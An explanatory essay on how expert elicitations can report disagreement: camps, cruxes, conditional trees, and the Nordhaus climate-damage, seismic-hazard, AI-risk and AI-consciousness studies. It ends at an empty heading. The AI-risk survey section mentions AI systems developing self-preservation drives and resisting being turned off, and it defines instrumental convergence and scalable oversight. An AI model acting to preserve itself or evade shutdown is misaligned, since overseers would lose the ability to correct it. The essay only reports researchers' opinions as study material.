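# Reporting Schools of Thought and Cruxes Instead of a Single Expert Estimate

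## What can an expert elicitation report besides one number?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgments about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. Governments and researchers use it when a decision must be made before research can settle the question. The organisers often combine the answers into a single figure, but they can also report the disagreement itself in several ways.

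An early study of climate change shows why it matters what an elicitation reports. In *Expert opinion on climate change*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) reported in-depth interviews with nineteen experts on what global warming would cost the world economy under three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), a review hostile to Nordhaus that quotes his article at length, lists the experts as ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. Nordhaus was one of the nineteen. Eighteen estimated the loss of output. The other, a climate scientist, refused because he thought global average temperature described the climate far too poorly to support any such estimate.

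Respondents' average best guess was that 3°C of warming by 2090 would reduce world output by 3.6%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, plotted that figure in its 2014 report as one of nineteen estimates, but the individual answers behind it varied widely. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) printed them all in *Climate Change Policy*, with averages for each discipline. In the columns below, "low" is the value respondents thought the loss had only a one-in-ten chance of falling under, and "high" is the value they thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

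| Loss of world output from 3°C by 2090 (%) | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 5.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Environmental economists | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | −0.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| All eighteen | 0.7 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

The natural scientists' best guess is almost nine times the mainstream economists'. Keen and colleagues put the gap at thirty times, but that figure probably refers to the potential for a "calamitous outcome", which Nordhaus was discussing in the passage they quote.

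The average was 3.6%, but no respondent's best guess lay between 3.0% and 5.0%. Fifteen of the eighteen respondents answered 3% or less. The two highest answers, 16.3% and 21%, made up more than half of the sum of all eighteen. Steve Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, complained that surveys like this one diluted the scientists' warnings with the economists' optimism. That is fair, but the average also misrepresented most of the economists. Without the two highest answers it would have been about 1.7%, so the reported figure was well above what most of them believed.

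The samples are tiny. The natural scientists' row matches the answers of two people, one at 21% and one at 5%, too few to represent the opinion of a profession.

### Distributions and pooling

An expert elicitation recruits and questions people differently from an opinion poll. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk drawing on his own studies of climate and energy experts, M. Granger Morgan explains that the aim is usually to cover the range of responsible judgment in a field, not to draw a representative sample. The number of experts who hold a view therefore carries little information. Morgan also warns that some subjects have knowledgeable people but nobody who can predict, and that this danger is greater when a question depends more on how individuals and societies behave. The cost of warming a century from now is surely such a question.

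The probabilities in an elicitation measure how strongly a person believes something, given all their evidence. They are subjective, but they must still obey the laws of probability. For a quantity such as travel time or economic loss, one probability is not enough, so the interviewer tries to draw out a whole subjective probability distribution, which describes how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. It can be written as a function F(x), the probability the expert gives to the true value being x or less.

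Morgan's example is a colleague's drive to the airport. He first asks for the longest the drive could take. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a trip of 60 and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, which the colleague puts between 25 and 30. Next, he asks for probabilities at points in between. The colleague gives a 0.98 chance of taking less than 60 minutes, so F(60) = 0.98, and a 0.65 chance of taking more than 40, so F(40) = 0.35. A handful of such points is enough to draw the curve. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Even with this care, experts tend to draw their curves too narrow. Across 21 studies, true values fell outside the stated ranges far more often than they should have.

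Nordhaus collected 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates from each respondent, with the 50th serving as the best guess. One respondent gave 10%, 21% and 30% for the loss at 3°C. Another gave a gain of 0.5%, then losses of 0.3% and 0.5%. Best guesses alone would not show that each was fairly sure and that their ranges were far from overlapping.

Pooling combines several such judgments into one estimate, which can be a single number or a distribution. The pooled estimate depends on the pooling rule. The same eighteen best guesses have a mean of 3.6% and a median of 1.9%. In later work, Nordhaus dropped the three highest and three lowest answers before averaging. Doing that here gives about 1.8% and removes both natural scientists' answers. Weighting the three disciplines in the table equally would give 7.0%.

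Pooling whole distributions keeps more of the information. Roughgarden and Schneider fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, cut the range of possible losses into 100 narrow bands, and averaged the probability that the respondents gave to each band. For a band from x₁ to x₂ the pooled probability is

(1/18) × Σ [Fᵢ(x₂) − Fᵢ(x₁)],

where Fᵢ is the curve of respondent i and the sum runs over all eighteen. The pooled distribution peaks near zero, has a mean of 4.04%, and puts the chance of losing more than a tenth of world output at above one in ten. The long tail is visible, which is a real gain over the bare 3.6%. Its owners are not. Fifteen of the eighteen had put their own 90th percentile below a 10% loss, so the pooled tail comes mainly from the other three. Roughgarden and Schneider themselves cautioned against calling the result a consensus. Specialists disagree about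 when to pool at all, and that argument needs more than one survey.

### Four other things to publish

The simplest alternative is a separate distribution for each camp. A camp is a group of experts whose judgments the organisers report together because the members share a view; if they also share their reasons for it, the camp is a school of thought. Separate distributions show who believes what, which can matter a good deal to policy. Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' best guesses into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate, and the recommended carbon tax came out about six times as high as with his original assumptions. However, grouping experts by discipline can still hide disagreement. The averages in the environmental economists' row can only come from three respondents, with best guesses of 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. They clearly did not form a camp, and their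 average of 6.6% hides as much disagreement as the overall average does.

An elicitation can also report experts' reasons, which even well-grouped distributions leave out, in an argument map. This is a diagram of claims with links showing which claims support or attack which others, and it need not contain any probabilities. For example, one claim might be that 3°C of warming would cost the world little. Nordhaus supports it with a 1991 analysis that classed about 87% of American output, including manufacturing, finance and government, as negligibly affected by climate because the work happens in controlled environments. Keen and colleagues object that floods and fires damage factories and offices too, that people cannot work where heat becomes lethal, and that manufacturing needs energy and materials from outside the building. The map would show each of these points as a box with an arrow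 to the claim it supports or attacks, so a reader could see which objections have replies.

Some of those claims matter more to the experts' conclusions than others do. To find out which, the organisers need to fix the ultimate question, U, which is the long-range question the study is meant to answer. In the forecasting exercises on AI risk, U is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. For the climate case, let U be whether 3°C of warming costs more than a tenth of world output. A crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's forecast of U substantially, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is. Readers can learn from a list of cruxes what would change the experts' minds.

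The likelihood condition in that definition helps determine how strong a crux is. According to Keen and colleagues, Nordhaus later assumed that a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward, would cut world output by 25%. He put the chance of a collapse at 0.6% for 3°C of warming by 2090. News of a collapse would have greatly changed his forecast, but he hardly expected to hear any, so the question was a weak crux for him. It would be a strong one for someone who thought a collapse fairly likely. An older technique of Morgan's is similar. He gives experts a set of cards, each naming a factor, and has them sort the cards once by how strongly each factor influences the answer and once by how much it adds to their uncertainty, and the two orders can differ.

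A conditional tree takes the forecast apart step by step. It is a branching set of questions in which each forecast supposes the answers above it. Its building block is the conditional forecast, written P(U|C), the probability of U on the supposition that C happens. With one branching, the pieces combine as

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

C is the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Three invented experts all put the chance of U at 2% if C does not happen.

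| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.6% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Second expert | 20% | 90% | 19.6% |
| Third expert | 20% | 5% | 2.6% |

The first two experts disagree only about the ocean, and the second and third disagree only about the economy. The first and third disagree about both, but they seem to agree if only the last column is printed. The third expert's view is plausible, since Keen and colleagues cite economists in whose model a slowdown of the circulation slightly benefits people on balance. So the tree shows where forecasts diverge, and it can reveal disagreements between people whose final numbers match. Morgan describes a related use of trees in health research, where John Evans and colleagues asked experts how likely each of several biological models was to be the right account of how low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer.

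### Why experts give different answers

How much any of this helps depends on why the experts' estimates differ. Some differ because the experts have different information, such as when one has read a study that another hasn't read or has forgotten. These differences shrink when experts share what they know. Morgan brings a junior colleague to his interviews who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a group's published results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer.

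More often, Morgan reports, the expert knows the work but discounts it, for instance because they doubt how the group calibrates its instruments. More reading will not remove that difference, because it comes from different models of how the world works, including which evidence to trust. Much of the gap in the 1994 survey looks to be of this kind. In a figure caption from the article, quoted by Keen (2019) in *climate change economics stupidity*, Nordhaus described mainstream economists as confident that societies would adapt and natural scientists as worried about large, irreversible changes such as shifts in ocean currents, and people can hold either view after seeing the same temperature record.

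Experts may also give different answers without disagreeing, because they read the question differently. Probability words are a well-known source of this problem. When members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they attached to "likely" varied over four orders of magnitude. Numerical answers remove that ambiguity, but the quantity being estimated can still be unclear. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence value of species was irrelevant to his answer: "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected large losses also tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, a category that would include losses such as extinct species. Some of the ninefold gap may therefore come from different views of what counts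 as a loss, though we can't tell from the survey how much.

The four outputs matter most where experts hold different models. Reading the same papers can narrow disagreements that come from different information, but differences between models remain, and a decision-maker may want to know which model produced which number. The outputs can also reveal that experts interpreted the question differently. If one expert's part of an argument map includes extinct species and another's covers only the market economy, the two have been estimating different things. In a conditional tree, the sign is that experts agree on every physical step but split at the last one, where events are translated into "damage". That split may still be a real dispute about how economies adapt, so the organisers have to go back and ask what each expert took "damage" to include.

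## When should experts' judgments be kept apart?

If ten laboratories weigh the same object, the average of their readings is probably closer to the true weight than most of the ten, because the errors partly cancel. But when experts reason from different models of the climate, if one model is right and the others are wrong, averaging mixes the right answer with the wrong ones, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. David Keith argued on these grounds against combining climate experts' views in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), a year after he and Morgan published interviews with such experts. He wrote that analysts who have trouble combining opinions should take it as a warning and try a different kind of analysis, rather than look for a better formula.

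Keith blamed the pooling of experts' judgments on the audience analysts had in mind. Too much climate policy analysis, he thought, amounted to preparing tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to weigh costs against benefits. That dictator would want one model running from emissions to economic losses, which needs an input at every stage, so the analyst has to pool judgments. But no one person decides climate policy, and the problem differs from place to place in ways that an end-to-end model tends to leave out. Keith preferred less ambitious analyses, which give more robust results and depend less on combined opinion.

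Morgan generally prefers to display the range of judgments too. If experts use very different models of the science, he warns, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. In a 2014 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he suggested instead running the analysis separately with each expert's judgments to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Separate curves for the climate

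Morgan and Keith published an early example of separate reporting in 1995. Sixteen climate scientists gave probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the chart showed each scientist's answer separately. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues did the same with fourteen leading climate scientists in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010). They interviewed each scientist face to face about three scenarios for radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space.

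Zickfeld and colleagues found that even for a moderate increase in forcing, experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C. Some of the interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of an expert's distribution, did not overlap. When two experts' ranges do not overlap, one gives at least a 75% chance that warming will exceed a certain temperature, while the other gives at least a 75% chance that it will not reach that temperature. A pooled curve would probably have peaked somewhere between the two experts' estimates.

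Reporting the experts' judgments separately also showed where they agreed. All fourteen ranked cloud feedbacks, the ways clouds respond to warming and then strengthen or weaken it, as their largest source of uncertainty. Ten thought climate sensitivity was more likely to exceed 4.5°C than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had implied. They put the chance above 17%, the figure Zickfeld and colleagues inferred from the panel's "likely" range, which ended at 4.5°C. Most of the fourteen also expected twenty more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly, so a government could not count on the disagreement going away if it waited.

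In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan suspects that this happens often, and that the panel's consensus judgments tend to be tighter than those investigators give when interviewed alone. He advised the panel to elicit judgments from each member of an author team before the team starts on a joint statement.

Publishing each expert's curve assumes that the expert has one. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, tested that assumption with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds five red balls and five blue ones, and another holds ten balls, red or blue, in unknown proportions. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies that they give red a 50% chance in both. Yet they would rather bet on red from the urn whose contents they know.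 No set of probabilities fits all these choices. Researchers call this preference ambiguity aversion, and some defend it as a rational response to poor information.

Millner and colleagues asked 29 scientists for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for climate sensitivity, and then offered them bets. At the median, for example, a scientist chose between winning $50 if the true value was above it and winning $50 if it was below. Someone who meant the answer as a median should be indifferent. The scientist then chose between one of those bets and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. Anyone who was indifferent within each pair but strictly preferred either the urn or the climate bet had beliefs that no probability distribution could describe.

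Five of the 29 made inconsistent choices of this kind about the climate, and nine did so in Ellsberg's original puzzle. Three of those nine were also inconsistent about the climate, compared with two of the other twenty. This suggests that ambiguity was the cause, but the evidence is weak because the one-sided test gave P = 0.083 and the result rests on five people. The link was stronger for bets on the 95th percentile alone (P = 0.045), which makes sense because measurements constrain the upper end of climate sensitivity least. The inconsistent scientists did not have noticeably wider distributions than the rest, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that it is based on firm knowledge.

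The curves seem to represent most of these scientists' beliefs fairly. Millner and colleagues chose climate sensitivity because it is unusually well studied, and they expect ambiguity to be more common for quantities that scientists understand less well. They suggest asking an expert for a range of probabilities instead of a single curve when the expert's choices reveal ambiguity.

### One disagreement and two averages

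Suppose that one camp puts the probability of the ultimate question, U, at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. These figures come from the sceptics and the worried experts in an exercise on AI risk. Their plain average is 10.06%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), which gives about 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the worried camp. The pooled odds are

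√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173,

and turning those odds back into a probability gives 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%. Both rules treat the camps equally and both are respectable, but one answer is six times the other, and nobody in either camp believes either of them.

The rules differ because the plain average depends almost entirely on the worried camp, while the geometric mean of the odds gives the sceptics' confidence a great deal of influence. If the sceptics cut their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the plain average falls only from 10.06% to 10.00%, but the geometric mean falls tenfold, to 0.17%.

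There is a decent argument for the 10%. Someone who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, and who would adopt the forecast of whichever camp was right, should believe 10%. But those even odds are a judgment about the camps that can't be derived from the forecasts. A reader who gives the worried camp only a one-in-ten chance of being right gets 2.1% from the same two forecasts.

Morgan's advice avoids this problem, at least until someone has to act. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk completely and is worth buying whenever its cost, as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy, is lower than the probability of the catastrophe. Both camps would buy it at a cost of 0.1% and neither would at 30%, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision in either case. At 5%, the worried camp would buy it and the sceptics would not. An analyst who pools their estimates first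 would recommend it at that cost using the plain average but reject it using the geometric mean of the odds, so the recommendation depends on a choice of formula that the reader may never hear about.

### Pooling inside a calculation

Morgan says an analyst should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, meaning one whose output doesn't rise in proportion to its input. Suppose damage grows with the square of warming, and two experts' medians are 0.8°C and 1.8°C, the lowest and highest in the 2010 study. The squares of these medians are 0.64 and 3.24, which average 1.94. If the analyst averages the temperatures first, the model gets 1.3°C and returns 1.69, which is 13% too low.

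With only one uncertain input, an analyst can avoid that error by averaging the experts' full distributions and running the whole mixture through the model. This gives the same result as running each expert's distribution separately and averaging the results. With several inputs, even this precaution fails. Let C again be a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and suppose that a loss of more than a tenth of world output, U, can happen only if C does. Two hypothetical experts disagree about the probability of C and the probability of U given C, but agree on the overall probability of U.

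| | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Each input averaged, then multiplied | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both experts think that U has a 9% chance. Averaging their inputs gives 25%, because it combines one expert's pessimism about the ocean with the other's pessimism about the economy. An expert's beliefs about different parts of a problem are often related, and averaging each part separately loses that relationship. The analyst should calculate each expert's result before combining them.

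### Expert 5

Pooling caused a different problem in a 1980s study of earthquake hazard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was estimating the hazard at nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Strong earthquakes are rare there and instruments had recorded few of them, so Livermore relied heavily on experts. One panel judged where earthquakes might start and how often. A second panel, of five people, chose ground-motion models, which predict how hard the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Livermore pooled the answers into a mean yearly probability for each level of shaking.

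One member of the second panel, whom later accounts call Expert 5, chose a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and that model largely determined the panel's mean. As an invented example, suppose that four experts put the yearly chance of some damaging level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times what it would be without the fifth expert. A parallel study by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, had produced much lower mean hazards for the same region, and regulators had to make sense of both.

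The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the institute sponsored a panel, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, to work out how such studies should use experts. In its 1997 guidance, the committee attributed many of the pitfalls to procedure rather than seismology. It recommended that the experts meet, examine the same data and question one another's models, instead of simply having their separate answers averaged. Each expert should then stop advocating a favourite model and evaluate the whole range. This process may reveal a flaw in an unusual model to the expert who proposed it, or move the others towards the model if it is sound. The committee hoped that equal weights would then be fair, but it let the person in charge depart from them when one expert's position would otherwise distort the result.

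The committee still wanted a single final distribution that represented the views of the informed technical community as a whole. Reducing an outlier's weight makes sense for that goal. If only one seismologist in fifty would accept Expert 5's model, giving it a fifth of the weight is ten times too much. Morgan would presumably object, since he does not recruit experts as a representative sample. The dispute is about whether a model's popularity among well-informed people is evidence for it. It surely is to some extent, but much less so when most of them learned the model from the same few sources.

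Keith's complaint about imaginary dictators has less force here. A nuclear regulator really is a single authority, with a licence to grant or refuse.

### The case for one number

Averages have a good record on questions that someone can later score. They often beat most of the individuals who contributed to them, and part of the reason is arithmetic. For any set of estimates,

(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the estimates.

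Suppose three people guess 2, 4 and 9 and the truth is 6. Their average, 5, is off by 1, while the closest guess is off by 2. The formula guarantees only that the average's squared error is no larger than the mean squared error of the individual guesses. The average tends to do much better than that when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth, as they do here.

The guarantee also covers camps with incompatible models. If one camp forecasts 0.12% and the other 20%, a forecast of 10% has a lower squared error than picking a camp at random would have on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. This is a serious argument for pooling. Someone who has to state one number and has no idea which camp to trust should prefer the average to a random pick, even though nobody holds the average view. The argument is less useful to someone who has reasons to trust one camp more, and separate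 distributions make those reasons easier to use.

Scoring can also settle which pooling rule to use. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared rules using 530 experts and 580 quantities whose true values were known. Pooling whole distributions and then taking the median predicted better than averaging the experts' medians, and giving more weight to experts who had performed well improved the predictions further. However, nobody can score forecasts on this field's ultimate questions in time. A rule that works on quantities researchers can check this year may also work on forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, but that is an extrapolation.

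Separate reporting also has drawbacks. On a chart of fourteen curves, an expert with a poor argument gets as much space as an expert with a good one, and an interested party can quote whichever curve suits it. Pooling doesn't always prevent this, because even an expert with a small share of the weight can account for most of the result when the probabilities being averaged are small, as Expert 5 showed. A median or trimmed average resists outliers better, but it may exclude the people who know most, and trimming would have removed both natural scientists from the Nordhaus survey.

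Finally, some calculations do need one input. A licensing rule may compare a single hazard figure with a single limit, and a government can't charge two carbon taxes at once. In such cases, someone has to combine the experts' views or choose between them.

### Choosing a format

A sensible first step is to ask why the experts disagree. If they have seen different evidence, the organisers should share it among them and ask again. If the experts then seem to share a model and differ only through ordinary error, a pooled estimate will probably serve readers best, and the organisers can choose a pooling rule that has done well on similar questions.

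If the experts hold different models, the organisers should run the analysis once for each expert or camp. If every run leads to the same conclusion, they can publish a pooled figure without much harm, provided they also report that the conclusion does not depend on it. If the runs lead to different conclusions, they should first report the separate results and the point at which the conclusion changes. In the example above, readers would learn that the camps disagree about any precaution costing between 0.12% and 20% of what is at stake, which is more useful than a pooled figure of 10% or 1.7%.

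The organisers can also publish both formats, and they should when a rule or a later calculation requires one number. They would run each expert's judgments through the whole calculation separately, combine only the final results, and state the pooling rule and the weights. They should also give the result under a second reasonable rule, because a gap between the two results, such as a sixfold difference, shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of rule. If one expert's judgments are far from the rest, the organisers should include that expert's reasons so that readers can judge the argument as well as the curve.

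If a report publishes both the experts' individual distributions and a pooled number, people may quote only the pooled number, as happened with Nordhaus's 3.6%. Publishing both is still safer than publishing the pooled number alone, because readers can't recover the individual distributions from the average. With the distributions, they can combine the experts' judgments by whatever rule they like.

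## How are camps identified and reported separately?

A chart can clearly show the curves of fourteen climate scientists, but not those of a hundred. When an elicitation has many respondents, organisers who want to keep the disagreement visible have to group them. They can group respondents by profession, track record, forecasts, reasons, or the theory they hold. The choice matters because different methods can put the same people in quite different camps.

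### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

Delphi is a method of questioning experts in rounds. They answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Most Delphi studies aim for consensus, but in 1970 the American researcher Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi. Hsu and Sandford's *The Delphi Technique* describes its purpose as bringing out the strongest opposing views on an issue for policymakers to consider. Turoff had panellists rate how desirable and how feasible each policy was, and how important and how well founded each argument was. These ratings can show that two people reject the same policy for different reasons, one because they think it undesirable and the other because they think it would never work.

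Tapio (2003), in *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, developed a procedure for turning such disagreement into several pictures of the future. He applied it to Finnish transport policy, with panellists who represented interest groups in the traffic sector. He first showed them how gross domestic product, road traffic and the carbon dioxide emissions from that traffic had developed between 1970 and 1996. Each panellist then estimated, on behalf of their organisation, how the three would probably develop from 1997 to 2025 and how the organisation would like them to develop. They also gave their reasons and named the policies that would bring that future about. The first round used a fairly open questionnaire, and the second used fairly structured interviews.

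He then grouped the numerical answers by cluster analysis, a family of methods for putting similar answers together. A simple version treats each answer as a point with three coordinates, one for each quantity, and measures the distance between answers x and y as

√[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²].

Suppose one panellist expects output to rise by 80%, traffic by 60% and emissions by 40%. A second expects rises of 75%, 55% and 45%. A third expects output to rise by 80%, traffic to rise by 10% and emissions to fall by 30%. The first two answers are about 9 apart, and the third is 86 away from the first, so the first two would share a cluster. Finally, Tapio added the arguments behind each cluster's answers, which turned each group of numbers into a scenario.

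The interviews revealed a weakness in that panellists with similar numbers sometimes had different theories behind them. For example, two people might both expect traffic to grow slowly, one because of fuel taxes and the other because of an ageing population. Tapio also acknowledged that researchers using cluster analysis still have to choose the number of scenarios themselves, although he thought the analysis made their choice well argued.

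Combining the numbers with the arguments proved difficult. *The unholy marriage?*, a review of seven Finnish studies of this kind by researchers who had worked on them, reports that only one fully integrated the two. Either the numbers or the arguments dominated each of the other six. A later study of walking and cycling, on which Silonsaari worked, analysed the arguments more systematically and produced five scenarios for 2034.

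### Sorting by profession or by forecast

Profession is the easiest way to divide respondents into camps, because organisers can assign the groups before anyone answers and readers can check them. However, members of a profession may not share a view, as the three environmental economists in Nordhaus's survey showed. Track record is just as easy to check, and some exercises on AI risk compare domain experts with superforecasters, generalists who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions. As with pooling rules, though, accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

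Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, broke down some of his results by profession. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 people took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

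| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers differ greatly from the others on the first two statements but only slightly on the last. Their averages deserve little weight, though. Field doesn't say how many people are in the group, but its averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so there are probably seven. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded his study.

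Sorting people into camps by their forecasts ensures the members of a camp agree on the number, but it also guarantees a gap between the camps. Suppose a hundred people's forecasts on the ultimate question are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Splitting them in the middle gives two camps with averages of about 25% and 75% and accounts for three-quarters of the variance, even though there is no natural break. Comparing only the lowest and highest thirds widens the gap to about 67 points. Cluster analysis has a similar problem, since a program set to find three clusters will usually return three whether or not the answers fall into natural groups.

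Camps chosen for their extreme forecasts will also tend to move closer when asked again, even if nobody has learned anything, because some people give extreme answers partly due to a passing mood or a misreading. Some exercises on AI risk have recruited camps by their forecasts. That is a reasonable way to get people with opposing views into a discussion, but the initial distance between the camps isn't a finding. A better test of whether the camps are real is whether they also differ on a question that wasn't used to sort them.

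### Sorting by reasons

Grouping experts by their reasons comes closer to identifying schools of thought, but the organisers have to decide which reasons to ask about. Field started from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety concerns, then reworded the nine most common as statements.

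The answers fell into two patterns. In the first, which Field called "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn the systems off. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tended to think that self-preservation drives would emerge and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The split also appeared in a separate question about when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

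But these are groups of answers, not groups of people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may account for as little as 6% of the variation in the other. He doesn't report how many respondents held either view, and many must have held parts of both. He reports that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

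Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation. Another was scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of respondents were familiar with the idea, so the 15% amounts to three or four people.

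Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting it. But people who worry about a risk are also more likely to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work. Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving survey respondents one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asking them to rate the statements again. He found no clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause of the split.

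### Sorting by theory

Experts who disagree about whether an AI system is conscious often disagree about what consciousness is. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, therefore reports results separately for thirteen "stances" and specifies what would count as evidence under each. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. Others are informal, such as the biological analogy stance, under which broad similarities to living organisms count as evidence of consciousness.

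The model's evidence consists of answers about 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based or represents itself differently from other things. Sixteen experts estimated the probability that leading language models of 2024 had these indicators, though only six answered every question. Shiller and colleagues averaged the answers and ran the model hundreds of times, randomly setting each indicator as present or absent, so that one with an average probability of 0.8 was present in about 80% of the runs. In each run, the indicators raise or lower the probability that the system has each of twenty broader features, such as intelligence or attention. The links up to this point are the same for every stance, but the stances differ in which features matter for consciousness and how much.

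The strength of each link is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if the system is conscious with how probable it is if the system is not. Every system starts with a probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a stance treats a feature as very strong evidence of consciousness and as rare in systems that aren't conscious. In one such setting, the likelihood ratio is about 8.5 if the feature is present and 0.06 if it is absent. Taken alone, its presence would raise the probability of consciousness from 17% to 63%, and its absence would lower it to about 1%.

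Shiller and colleagues compared the language models with humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The results are medians across the runs:

| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | All stances, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 language models | 0.02 (biological analogy, field mechanisms) | 0.57 (cognitive complexity) | 0.08 |
| Chickens | 0.20 (higher-order thought) | 0.82 (embodied agency) | 0.47 |
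| Humans | 0.60 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.96 (biological analogy) | 0.85 |
| ELIZA | below 0.03 | 0.03 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.006 |

The same expert answers give language models a 2% probability of being conscious under one stance and 57% under another. Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the combined result as an 8% chance that the models are conscious, because it depends heavily on the starting probability, which they chose partly to make differences easy to see. Starting at 0.5 would raise the probability for humans from 0.85 to 0.95. They have more confidence in the comparisons, which show that the evidence counts against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than it counts against consciousness in ELIZA.

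They combined the stances in two ways, first with equal weights and then with weights based on how plausible thirteen consciousness experts found each stance on a scale from 0 to 10. Both methods gave 0.08 for language models. Averaging the experts' ratings made the weights fairly even. The stance rated most plausible got about 11% of the total weight, and the one rated least plausible got about 3%. Individual experts' ratings were much further apart. Biological analogy averaged 5.5, but three experts rated it 0 or 1 and seven rated it 7 or higher.

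Sorting by theory avoids assigning experts to camps, which would have been difficult here because five of the thirteen gave their top rating to more than one stance, and one gave a 9 to five different stances. The drawback is that the analysts have to work out what each theory implies. Shiller and colleagues did this by drawing on the literature and consulting specialists, but a theory's supporters might have done it differently. Shiller and colleagues also left out some positions, including panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world.

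### What rival camps agree on

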